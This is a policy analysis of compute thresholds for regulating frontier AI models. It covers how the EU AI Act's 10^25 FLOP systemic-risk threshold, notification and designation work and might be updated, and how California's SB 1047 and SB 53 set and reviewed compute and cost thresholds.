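A's provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. It reports 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP, explains how it reached the estimate and attaches benchmark forecasts. It can point out that A will use only 4 per cent of Grok 4's estimated compute, although that is still twice the legal threshold. If the forecasts are well supported, the provider should have a good case. The provider must treat A as a systemic-risk model from the moment A meets the condition until the Commission accepts that case. If the evidence is unclear, A remains in the category.

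B's position is less certain. Article 52(1) requires notification of any model that has high-impact capabilities, the condition in Article 51(1)(a), regardless of how much compute it took. On that wording, B's provider should notify the European Commission. But the Commission states in its guidelines that only the compute threshold and the rule on modified models currently trigger notification. It also treats a model as classified from the moment it has high-impact capabilities, so B may already be classified even though its provider doesn't have to report it.

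The Commission would have to discover B, through its own monitoring or a panel alert, and designate it. No presumption applies, so the Commission would have to show from the Annex XIII criteria that B's capabilities are equivalent. The low compute figure would weigh slightly against designation, but the benchmark results would weigh strongly in favour. If the provider believed the Commission had misread those results, it would probably have to go to court, because a request for reassessment requires new reasons.

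| | Model A: 2 × 10^25 FLOP, well behind the best | Model B: 5 × 10^24 FLOP, matches the best |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act first | The provider, by notifying | The Commission, by designating |
| Who bears the burden of proof | The provider | The Commission |
| When the duties start | When A meets the threshold | When the Commission informs the provider, if it relies on designation |
| How the model can leave | The Commission accepts the provider's arguments | Reassessment, at the earliest after six months |
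| Result if nobody makes a case | A is in the category | B is outside it in practice |

### Use of these powers up to December 2026

No rebuttal, designation or panel alert appears to be public as of early December 2026. Article 52(6), as reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 52*, requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, but that list does not appear to be public either. The Commission may have accepted a rebuttal privately, because Article 52 requires it to publish only the list, while protecting confidential business information.

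The AI Office's known enforcement work has concerned other duties. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. One set of requests covered safety, security and monitoring. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

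In November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. He also described an open letter in which civil society groups urged the EU to build the capacity to check providers' claims, including their compute figures. Without such checks, the Commission depends largely on a provider's own estimate to learn that a model has crossed the 10^25 threshold.

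## Whether the Commission has used its power

The Commission does not appear to have used its power to amend the threshold. A web search and a news search on 4 December 2026 found no delegated act under Article 51(3), adopted or in draft, and no public consultation on one. The searches did not cover EUR-Lex (the EU's database of legislation), the Commission's consultation portal or its register of delegated acts, so an early draft could exist.

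The published wording is firmer evidence. The Future of Life Institute's copy of Article 51 still gave the threshold as 10^25 floating-point operations on 3 September 2026. However, an act adopted over the summer would not yet have changed the text, because Parliament and the Council normally have three months to object.

Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold by April 2026, but that it had not committed to doing so. In May, Digital Watch's *The implementation of the EU AI Act with a focus on general-purpose AI models* said the Commission had indicated that further guidance, including delegated acts, would clarify how it determines systemic-risk thresholds. This indication fell well short of announcing a new number.

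The threshold was still 10^25 on two dates that were obvious occasions to change it. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission set 2 August 2026 as the start of full enforcement, including fines.

### How the Commission reads Article 51(3)

The European Commission's question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that the Act "initially lays down" a threshold of 10^25. The March 2025 version, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, omits the word "initially". Both versions say the purpose of an update is to ensure that the threshold "continues to single out the most advanced models" as the state of the art evolves.

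This purpose is a reason to raise the threshold, because a number meant to single out the most advanced models has to rise roughly in step with the largest training runs. Algorithmic progress doesn't change this, since a new model that matches a leading 2023 model with less compute is not at today's frontier. On the Commission's reading, lowering the threshold would make sense only if the most advanced models themselves began to need less than 10^25 FLOP.

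The European Commission also expects the set of systemic-risk models to change with "potential societal adaptation to increasingly advanced models", meaning a capability that poses a systemic risk today may stop doing so once people learn to cope with it. Officials accept that some models below the threshold may also pose systemic risks, for example through their reach or scaffolding (software around a model that lets it use tools or work through a task in steps). They would designate such models individually, which removes one of the main reasons for lowering the threshold.

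An update could also introduce "additional thresholds". Coverage would narrow if a model had to cross both the old threshold and a new one, and widen if crossing either were enough. The Commission has not indicated which approach it has in mind. It would probably introduce a new kind of threshold under its power to supplement benchmarks and indicators, because adding a threshold is different from amending an existing one.

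Officials have described the power differently over time. According to the questions and answers, the Commission "may" update the threshold. In its later FAQ on the 2025 guidelines, the Commission wrote that it "must adjust this threshold when necessary", and the law firm Pinsent Masons likewise reads Article 51(3) as a "statutory duty". In an August 2026 FAQ, the Commission described its yearly review of high-risk uses as an obligation but listed the threshold as something it can adapt.

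These statements are compatible if the duty arises only once a change is necessary. Outsiders can judge whether a change is necessary by checking the threshold against the Commission's stated purpose for it, which is to single out the most advanced models. The largest training runs are now far above the threshold and dozens of models exceed it, so it no longer serves that purpose and an increase looks overdue.

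The Commission has ruled out updating the threshold through the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that providers can use to show compliance. Using the Code would have been quicker, but Article 51(3) requires a delegated act.

### The study for the Joint Research Centre

The most detailed advice on the threshold is in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. It is one of six reports on general-purpose models produced by a pool of 15 outside experts, which the centre ran with the AI Office between September 2024 and June 2025. Heim also co-wrote the 2024 paper with Koessler. The editors warn that the recommendations should not be taken as the Commission's position.

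Erben and colleagues recommend using the threshold to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They advise against tracking a fixed level of capability, because improvements in method keep changing how much compute that level requires. They acknowledge that this is a policy choice and list it among the open questions. Regulators might want an early look at what is coming, or they might want to cover every model that reaches a given capability.

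They would raise the threshold to 10^26 now. They argue that at 10^25 the Act would cover too many models, including previous-generation ones that "likely do not pose systemic risks", and that the AI Office could not evaluate them all thoroughly. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, would no longer be covered at 10^26. Erben and colleagues estimate its training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with a simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 with a more detailed one, well above the current threshold but less than half the proposed one.

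Erben and colleagues' own forecast of the AI Office's workload is too uncertain to be much use for planning. Its confidence intervals for the number of models above 10^25, given for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, together span 25 to 2,007. Kumar and Manning's median of 77 by the end of 2026 is more useful. Their median for models above 10^26 on the same date is 24, slightly more than the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues want to identify. If that target refers to all covered models, rather than new ones in each period, 10^26 may already be too low to meet it.

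#### What would trigger a change

Erben and colleagues identify reasons to move the threshold in either direction. More efficient algorithms can justify lowering it, while societal adaptation and the regulator's limited capacity can justify raising it. Society might adapt, for example, by using newer AI models to help defend against the risks of older ones.

Erben and colleagues give these pressures different weights in their framework. They start with regular increases in the threshold to match growth in training compute, which they put at four- to fivefold a year. If evaluations consistently find minimal risk in the covered models, the regulator should raise the threshold further. When capabilities spread to cheaper models, they would turn to other regulatory tools first and lower the threshold only as a "last resort". Lowering it could bring many old models into the category, and the regulator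 might need an extra condition, such as a development date, to keep them out.

One development that would undermine the framework is developers repeatedly reusing the same base models and improving them with methods that need little additional compute. Capabilities would then advance while the compute total barely moved, and changing the threshold would not fix that. Erben and colleagues see no sign of this yet, although they also write that the link between capabilities and the compute used in pre-training (the large initial training phase) has weakened. Both observations can be true if developers are using a lot of compute for later training, which also counts towards the total.

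The threshold might instead have to come down if algorithmic efficiency improves faster than training compute grows. Erben and colleagues believe compute is still growing faster, but they stress that the measurements are uncertain. Efficiency experiments at the scale of frontier models cost too much for most researchers, so Erben and colleagues ask whether enforcement authorities could fund their own.

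#### How often, and who decides

A threshold has to work until the next one replaces it. Erben and colleagues calculate that if the regulator reviews the threshold every six months, it should allow for training compute to double between reviews. At fivefold annual growth, the more precise figure is 2.2x, and a yearly review would need to allow for 5x.

Their calculation leaves out the time it takes to adopt a delegated act, which is about six months even without an extension. Suppose the Commission reviews the threshold every six months and each change takes another six months to come into force. A threshold based on today's evidence would then stay in force until a year from now, so it would have to allow for growth of 4x to 5x. With yearly reviews, the gap would be 18 months and the threshold would have to allow for growth of 8x to 11x.

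If the Commission allows for growth in training compute when it sets a threshold, the threshold will cover too few models at first. Suppose it wanted the threshold never to fall below a tenth of the largest training run. Starting from the 5 × 10^26 FLOP estimated for Grok 4 and assuming fivefold annual growth, it would need to set the threshold at 2.5 × 10^26 to last a year. When that threshold came into force after six months, the largest run would be about 1.1 × 10^27, so only models within a factor of about 4.5 of the largest would be covered. The threshold would reach the intended factor of ten six months later, just as its replacement came into force.

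Erben and colleagues compare three ways of making the adjustments:

| Approach | How the number changes | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic threshold | Automatically, for example to a tenth of the largest known run | Developers find it hard to plan, and the formula may miss gains in efficiency |
| Regular review | At fixed dates, after consulting industry and technical experts | Reviews may come too late, and developers can time their projects around them |
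| Ongoing assessment | Whenever a permanent expert body sees a need | The body needs a large, skilled staff, and changes may surprise developers |

In all three cases, a leading developer could push the threshold up or down by disclosing information selectively. This is a serious problem for a formula tied to the largest known training run, because one company's announcement could change the threshold for everyone.

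The study is not entirely consistent about which approach is best. In the summary, Erben and colleagues recommend that the enforcement authority review the threshold twice a year, with advice from technical experts. Each review would consider how many models the threshold covers, how much recent models have improved, and how algorithmic efficiency has changed. In chapter 4, they tentatively prefer ongoing assessment by a dedicated regulatory body, because it would build expertise and could respond quickly to breakthroughs. The two recommendations are compatible if a permanent body monitors the field, formally reviews the threshold every six months, and can call an earlier review. They also suggest an emergency procedure and a minimum period between threshold changes.

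The AI Office is already "continuously monitoring" technological and industrial developments, according to the Commission's questions and answers. The study's proposal would mainly add a timetable and known criteria, so that outsiders could tell when a change was due. Erben and colleagues also propose that the regulator publish a non-binding range for future thresholds. A typical training run takes two to six months, and developers may begin planning the infrastructure up to a year before it starts, so they need to know roughly what threshold will apply when they finish.

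### The arguments over the number

An unsigned submission in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, asked for the same increase in mid-2025. It urged the Commission to speed up "the delegated act" and raise the threshold to 10^26, ideally before the duties began to apply on 2 August. The phrase suggests that the author expected such an act, but it is weak evidence that officials had drafted one. The timing was also unrealistic, because with at most a few months left, the Commission would have had to choose the number almost at once and then persuade both Parliament and the Council to waive most of their objection period.

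The author's main reason was that a threshold of 10^25 is too blunt and covers less capable models than legislators intended. Several other requests would also have narrowed coverage. Developers would no longer have to count compute spent on generating synthetic data, and a modified model would not be covered merely because its original and added compute totaled more than 10^25. The author also wanted an optional test based on capabilities. The author is an interested party, but the argument about the definition does not depend on these requests, and Erben and colleagues reached the same number independently of any compliance costs.

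Providers of weaker models can already rebut the presumption, which is an argument for keeping the current threshold, but officials with limited capacity could not easily handle dozens of rebuttals.

A more serious objection to raising the threshold is that older models do not become less dangerous when better ones appear. Erben and colleagues reply that society may have adapted by then, and that the Commission can still designate a model below the threshold. The strength of this reply depends on whether defences improve as fast as the frontier moves, and they concede that the relationship between capabilities and systemic risk is "poorly understood". Under their framework, evidence would come from evaluations of covered models. But the Act's evaluation duties did not yet apply when they recommended 10^26, so they relied on a judgement that the older models were probably safe.

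Designation also puts the burden of proof on the Commission instead of the provider. Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP would shift that burden for every model between the two, which is a reason to pair the increase with a plan to designate the few that still matter.

Legal predictability is another argument for leaving the threshold unchanged, and Bertuzzi presents the whole question as a test of how predictability fits with keeping the rules up to date. Developers commit money and processors long before a model is finished, so a new threshold can change their duties partway through development. This is a good argument against lowering the threshold and against frequent, unannounced changes, but a much weaker one against raising it, which can only release developers from duties they were already preparing to meet. An unchanged threshold also provides less stability than it seems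 to, because it applies to smaller companies each year as training gets cheaper.

The argument for lowering the threshold also rests on the same fall in costs. As methods improve, a threshold that never falls will miss more models capable of a given harm. Erben and colleagues cite the V3 and R1 models from the Chinese company DeepSeek as recent examples of that improvement. Hacker already wanted a threshold of 10^24 in 2023.

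However, a tenfold cut would also bring in many models that are neither advanced nor dangerous, and nobody knows precisely how fast the threshold should fall. Designating a few unusually efficient models individually is better than lowering the threshold for all models. The argument for a cut becomes much stronger if efficient and dangerous models become too common for the Commission to designate one at a time. Even then, the Commission would have to give up its stated aim of singling out the most advanced models, or at least add a second aim.

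Raising the threshold would matter most to older models if it happened soon. Providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 ends at about May 2025, and 31 of its 33 entries have estimates below 10^26. If a threshold of 10^26 came into force before August 2027, those 31 would lose the presumption before their providers had to meet the systemic-risk duties, although some may never have been on the EU market. The Commission would have to start by early February 2027 to allow six months for the procedure. If Parliament or the Council extended the objection period, the process would take about nine months, and the Commission would have needed to start by early November 2026.

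## SB 1047: annual regulations on compute, with a cost floor the agency could not change

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have required a California agency to issue regulations on the compute thresholds by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whereas the European Commission decides for itself when its threshold needs to change. The bill also limited the effect of those regulations. To be covered, a newly trained model had to cost more than $100 million as well as exceed the compute threshold, and only the Legislature could change the cost figure.

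### From similar performance to a cost floor

State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. The 8 April version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) applied its duties to "covered models". A model was covered if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with enough compute that it could be expected to perform at least as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024.

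The second route would have widened coverage automatically. If methods improve threefold a year, matching a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations takes about 3.3 × 10^25 operations in 2025, 1.1 × 10^25 in 2026 and 3.7 × 10^24 in 2027. The effective threshold would have fallen as fast as methods improved, without anyone having to estimate that rate in advance.

It would have been hard to apply, though. In mid-2024 the threshold was roughly ten times the compute of any existing model, so developers had no 10^26 model of 2024 to compare theirs with. The first models to pass 10^26 came in 2025 and benefited from another year of progress, so developers would have had to extrapolate from smaller models to a hypothetical 2024 model at the threshold.

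The April version also let developers exempt a covered model before training if they expected it to score lower on all relevant benchmarks than a model that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities, and to be no more capable in general. This would have exempted some of the harmless models that the second route covered.

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, earlier amendments had mistakenly left the words "in 2024" in the 10^26 test, and Wiener agreed to remove them. Read literally, those words might have limited the test to models trained that year.

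Wiener then announced that models would also have to cost at least $100 million to train to be covered. He wanted to stress that the bill applied only to the "absolute largest models" and not to start-ups, according to Transformer's *Wiener*, a news report. The 5 June version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) included the cost floor and dropped the similar-performance route, so a model now had to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million.

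The blogger Zvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, called the cost floor a big change that severely weakened the bill. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post thought it mattered less, because if money buys capability at all efficiently, the first hazardous model will be expensive. That argument is good for the first such model but weaker for its imitators. If training methods become three times as efficient each year and chips deliver 49 per cent more computation per dollar, a capability that costs $200 million to train costs about $45 million a year later.

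### Who could change the compute number

Under the 5 June version, only the Legislature could change the threshold. A planned Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology would have issued guidance by July 2026 on "information relevant to" deciding whether a model was covered, and reviewed it at least every two years. The previous version called for guidance on "technical thresholds and benchmarks", which made more sense when the definition of a covered model depended on benchmarks.

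The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which heard the bill on 18 June, added the power to update the compute threshold. Its staff analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), explains why the threshold might have to move in either direction. Staff thought it possible but unlikely that GPT-4 could cause a "critical harm", meaning mass casualties, $500 million of damage from certain causes, or something comparably grave. With better data and model designs, however, a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be able to, and the threshold would have to come down. Alternatively, models trained with 10^26 operations might prove harmless. In five years it might make no sense to test them rigorously when models a thousand times larger existed, and raising the threshold would at least keep the Division from being overwhelmed.

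The committee gave the power to the Division and moved the Division to the Government Operations Agency. Since the Division would now decide both whom the law covered and how strictly to enforce it, the committee placed it under a five-member Board of Frontier Models. In August, legislators removed the Division from the bill. The Government Operations Agency would write the regulations instead, and an enlarged Board would have to approve them.

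| Version (2024) | A new model was covered if it had | A fine-tuned model counted as new if it had | Who could update the compute numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April | More than 10^26 operations, or similar expected performance | No such rule | Legislature only |
| 5 June | More than 10^26 operations and a cost above $100 million | More than 25% of the original model's compute | Legislature only |
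| 20 June and 3 July | The same | At least 3 × 10^25 operations | Frontier Model Division, under a five-member Board |
| August (final) | The same | At least 3 × 10^25 operations and a cost above $10 million | Government Operations Agency, with approval from a nine-member Board |

The legal standard for updates also changed. In the 3 July version, the California Legislature wanted the definition to apply to models posing the "greatest risk" of critical harm, but the final version changed this to "significant risk". The earlier standard was relative, so the compute threshold should rise as larger and more dangerous models appear and older ones no longer pose the greatest risk. Under the later standard, a model that poses a significant risk is still one the definition is meant to cover, even if more dangerous ones follow. The change therefore weakened the case for raising the threshold simply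 because training runs had grown, and strengthened the case for lowering it if smaller models became dangerous.

### The dispute over the agency's power

In July, the law firm Orrick (2024) warned clients that the Division would have to revisit the definition every year and that its updates "may expand the applicability of the bill". A company not covered in 2026 could therefore become covered in 2027.

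A coalition letter published by the International Center for Law & Economics (2024) objected to the cost test in the definition itself. It argued that the cost of a training run is not always clear, and that the Division would have an incentive to search companies' financial records for models that should be covered. The signatories also complained that a company whose model crossed the threshold would be regulated "in perpetuity", while a competitor would be treated differently six months later because prices had fallen.

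The arithmetic behind the last complaint is correct. If computation per dollar improves by 49 per cent a year, a training run that costs $110 million costs about $90 million six months later. The first developer would have had all the bill's duties and the second none, though both used the same amount of compute. But "in perpetuity" goes too far. The developer assessed cost once, at the start of training, but the agency could raise the compute number, and nothing in the text would have kept older models covered if they fell below the new number.

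Wiener also argued publicly with the start-up incubator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm a16z. Fortune (2024) reported that a16z had said the bill would stifle open-source AI. On 1 July Wiener published his *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), and on 2 August a16z (2024) replied that the bill would create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles" for a competitive industry.

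The cost floor was the clearest answer to fears about the Division's power to update the compute threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the Division's discretion as "considerably constrained" by the legal standard and by its inability to alter the cost figure, which was "baked into" the definition. Supporters made the same point twice in their *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) told companies that the $100 million cost figure was the key one to watch, because it was fixed in the statute while the compute number could change.

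This worked well for start-ups, but the committee recognised that the Legislature might have to change the cost figure itself if 10^26 operations came to cost less than $100 million and models of that size proved capable of critical harms.

### What the final text required

California legislators passed the bill on 28 and 29 August. The final text kept the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million until the end of 2026. By 1 January 2027, and annually thereafter, the agency had to issue regulations updating two compute thresholds, one for initial training and one for fine-tuning. From that date, the agency's number for initial training would replace 10^26, but the $100 million cost floor would stay.

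The bill set no maximum or minimum for either threshold and did not limit how far the agency could move one in a year. The bill is less clear on whether the agency had to change them at all. The agency had to issue regulations "to update" the thresholds, but it also had to make sure that the definition met the required standard. If the definition already met that standard with the existing thresholds, the agency could reasonably have readopted them.

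A duty with a fixed date is easier to enforce than the Commission's duty to act "when necessary". If the agency had missed the deadline, a California court could probably have ordered it to issue regulations, but not to choose a particular number. The yearly cycle would also have kept officials busy, because ordinary rulemaking in California includes at least 45 days of public comment and a legal review by a separate state office, and these regulations would also have needed the Board's approval.

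#### The standard and the three considerations

The updated definition had to reflect technological developments, scientific literature, and widely accepted national and international standards, and apply to models that pose a significant risk of causing or materially enabling critical harms. International standards could have led the agency to lower the compute threshold, since the EU's is a tenth of California's. But the agency might have been unable to meet the last requirement, because it could not change the cost floor. If a model costing $60 million posed a significant risk of critical harm, it would still have fallen below that floor, and no compute threshold could have brought it under the law.

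The agency also had to take three things into account:

1. the compute used to train covered models that someone had identified as reasonably likely to cause or materially enable a critical harm;
2. similar thresholds in federal law, guidance or regulations;
3. input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies.

The first consideration draws evidence only from models that the law already covers. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations and researchers find that a model trained with 4 × 10^25 gives real help with biological weapons. The law doesn't cover that model, so its compute doesn't count under the first consideration, even though the finding is the kind of evidence that would justify lowering the threshold. The agency could still have considered the finding as scientific literature or stakeholder input, and the list doesn't exclude other evidence.

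The first consideration also leaves out covered models that turn out to be harmless. The 5 June version required the Division to consider the compute of covered models both with and without hazardous capabilities when writing its guidance. The final text keeps only the models with hazardous capabilities. An agency that wants to raise the threshold needs to know about harmless models just above it, so this omission removed some of the best evidence for an increase.

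The agency would also have received less evidence directly than the Division would have. Under the July version, developers would have sent their compliance certificates and incident reports to the Division. Under the final version, they would have sent them to the Attorney General and published redacted audit reports, so the agency would have had to rely on what developers published and what the Attorney General passed on.

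The second consideration would have mattered little by 2027. The 10^26 figure matched a reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, compares the agency's power with the Commerce Department's discretion to adjust that threshold.

#### The Board's approval

The nine-member Board of Frontier Models was due to start in January 2026, a year before the first deadline. The Governor would have appointed five members, subject to Senate confirmation: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in AI safety, the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Speaker of the Assembly would have appointed two academics with AI expertise, and the Senate Rules Committee would have appointed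 the other two members.

Under SB 1047, the agency wrote the regulations on compute thresholds, and the Board approved them or withheld approval. The Board's role was therefore narrower than Zvi suggests in *Guide to SB 1047*, where he writes that it could adjust the thresholds. A regulation needed the Board's approval to take effect, so the Board could have blocked a change by doing nothing, whereas an EU delegated act takes effect if nobody objects.

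Board members had to be free of external influence and could have no financial interest in any entity the Board regulated. But they served at the pleasure of whoever appointed them, so a governor who disliked a proposed compute threshold could have replaced five of the nine, a majority.

#### If nobody acted

If the agency had not adopted a regulation before 1 January 2027, the original definition would have remained in force until it adopted one. That definition would have covered more models as more training runs exceeded 10^26 operations and $100 million in cost.

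It is unclear which numbers would have applied if the agency had adopted a regulation and the Board had then refused to approve it. The original definition would have applied until the agency "adopted" a regulation, but the regulation could not take effect without the Board's approval. A court would presumably have kept the original numbers in force, because otherwise the law would have had no compute threshold. The text also does not cover the case where the agency adopted a regulation in 2027 but missed the 2028 deadline. The most natural reading is that the 2027 numbers would have continued to apply.

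### How the cost floor limited the agency

A model had to meet both tests, so the effective threshold was the higher of the agency's number and the amount of compute that $100 million buys. That amount depends on the price of renting processors.

An Nvidia H100, the standard training chip when the bill was before the Legislature, has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second at the precision commonly used for training, or about 3.6 × 10^18 an hour. If a training run uses 40 per cent of that capacity, each chip performs about 1.4 × 10^18 useful operations an hour. At $2 per chip-hour, $100 million pays for 50 million chip-hours, or 7 × 10^25 operations. At $1, it pays for 1.4 × 10^26. At about $1.40, 10^26 operations cost $100 million, so the bill's compute and cost tests coincide.

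| Price per H100 hour | Operations that $100 million buys | Effective threshold if the agency's number is 10^26 | If the agency cuts it to 10^25 | If the agency raises it to 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 10^27 |
| $2 | 7 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 7 × 10^25 | 10^27 |
| $1.40 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^27 |
| $1 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 10^27 |
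| $0.50 | 2.8 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^26 | 10^27 |

The agency could have narrowed coverage as far as it liked but widened it only slightly. At $2 an hour, cutting the agency's compute threshold tenfold would have lowered the effective threshold by only 30 per cent, and at $1.40 or less it would have changed nothing. A tenfold increase would have had its full effect at $1.40 or more, and most of its effect even at 50 cents.

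Kumar and Manning's forecast allows a rough estimate of how many models a cut could have brought under the bill. Their medians for the end of 2026 imply 53 models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. If these were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about eight would lie above 7 × 10^25. The true number is probably lower, because smaller models are more common. Orrick was therefore right that an annual update could have expanded the bill's reach, but it would have added few newly trained models, and only while compute was fairly expensive.

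These figures are sensitive to the assumed utilization and price. At $2 an hour, $100 million buys about 5.3 × 10^25 operations at 30 per cent utilization and about 8.9 × 10^25 at 50 per cent. A developer that used its chips less efficiently would have reached the cost floor with a smaller model. Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations is close to the $1 case. At that optimistic price, the cost floor was already the higher of the two tests in 2024.

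The bill had the developer assess the cost, using "average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training". A company that owned its chips therefore couldn't avoid the law by citing its lower internal costs. But the bill did not define the average, and long contracts are usually cheaper than renting by the hour. A run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations costs $94 million at $1.10 an hour and $111 million at $1.30. A developer that could defend both prices could have chosen whether the law applied to it, as long as a court found the choice reasonable.

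#### Falling prices and inflation

Falling compute prices would have raised the effective threshold without anyone deciding to raise it. Suppose the compute a dollar rents grows by 49 per cent a year, in line with Epoch AI's figure for chip performance per dollar. If $100 million bought 7 × 10^25 operations at the start, it would buy about 10^26 after one year, 2.3 × 10^26 after three and 5.1 × 10^26 after five. Rental prices don't follow chip performance exactly, and a chip shortage could push them up for a while.

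The bill also adjusted the $100 million floor for inflation every year from January 2026, using a California consumer price index. At 3 per cent inflation, the floor would reach about $116 million after five years, and that sum would buy about 6.0 × 10^26 operations instead of 5.1 × 10^26. Indexing would therefore raise the amount of compute needed to reach the floor, as falling compute prices would, but by much less.

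A rising floor would have helped only a little with the problem of fixed thresholds. The largest training runs grow fivefold a year, so a threshold that rises by 49 per cent still falls behind them by a factor of about 3.4 each year. The number of covered models would have kept growing unless the agency raised its compute threshold faster.

Wiener's April version would have kept covering a given level of capability as it became cheaper to reach, but the cost floor would have let that capability drop out of the law. At $2 an hour, a 10^26 model of 2024 cost about $143 million. If methods improved threefold a year and hardware improved as above, a model with the same capability would have cost less than $100 million after about three months, and the agency could not have brought it back under the law.

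Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 has no minimum training cost and does not let the reviewing department change the compute threshold.

### The fine-tuning threshold

The bill treated a fine-tuned model as new if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The company that did the fine-tuning then became the model's developer and took on a developer's duties. From 2027 the agency would have set the compute threshold, but it could not have changed the $10 million floor, which was written into the statute.

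This rule applied only if the original model was already covered, as *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out. A company that added 3 × 10^25 operations to a model trained with 9 × 10^25 would have reached a total of 1.2 × 10^26 without producing a covered model. The European Commission's counting rules add the two amounts together.

At $2 an hour, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $43 million, and $10 million buys 7 × 10^24. The agency could therefore have lowered the fine-tuning threshold by a factor of more than four before reaching the cost floor. The floor would have corresponded to more than 3 × 10^25 operations only if the price fell below about 47 cents an hour. The agency would have had much more room to widen coverage for fine-tuned models than for new ones.

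The Assembly committee had a reason to want this threshold reviewed. A developer had to answer for versions of its model fine-tuned with up to nearly a third of the minimum compute for a covered model. The committee's staff doubted that developers could do this. They cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words), and OpenAI's advice that 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, begin to change a model's behaviour. The training figure is 65 million times the fine-tuning figure. Better evidence about how much fine-tuning makes a safe model unsafe might have led the agency to lower the threshold, which would have moved responsibility from the original developer to whoever did the fine-tuning.

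The $10 million floor, which legislators added in August, would have made this harder. It also introduced what looks like a drafting error, because it was written into the definition of a "covered model derivative", a lightly modified copy for which the original developer remained responsible. Under a literal reading, a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. A copy fine-tuned on 100 examples, the case that worried the committee, would have been neither a new covered model nor a fine-tuned derivative. A court might have corrected this, since the bill called for liberal construction in line with its purposes.

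### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he wrote that a central question in the debate was whether to regulate models by the cost and number of computations needed to develop them or by their actual risks regardless of those factors. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove equally or more dangerous. He warned that such a law could give the public a false sense of security. He also criticised the bill because it did not account for whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

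Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, and a framework that could keep pace with the technology.

The annual regulations would have partly met that last demand, because the agency could have changed the compute threshold every year in light of new research. But they could not have met his objection about small models. Wiener had added a cost floor to reassure start-ups, and it would have kept a specialised model that cost $5 million to train outside the law whatever threshold the agency chose. The April version would not have covered such a model either, unless it matched the general benchmark performance of a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. To cover it, legislators would have needed a test of dangerous capabilities, or a power like the Commission's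 to designate individual models.

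## SB 53: an annual review that can only recommend

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom convened a working group on frontier AI, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025, while Senator Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was before the Legislature.

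The working group thought training compute might be the most attractive of the measures based on the cost of building a model, but it advised against using compute alone.

The group also wanted thresholds to be easy to update. In the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, legislative staff quoted the group's advice that policymakers should have a way to update the numbers and also "to change the metrics altogether". This leaves open who should make the changes. Wiener's July draft gave the power to the Attorney General, but Wiener removed that provision two months later.

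### The Attorney General's power and its removal

The July draft placed its duties on "large developers", meaning anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. The Attorney General could adopt regulations updating the definition of "large developer" by 1 January 2027 and annually after that. The original definition would have applied until the first regulation.

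Committee staff wrote that the Attorney General would be "required" to update the definition, but the draft used the word "may". The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups noticed this and pointed out that an Attorney General could just as easily review the definition every five years.

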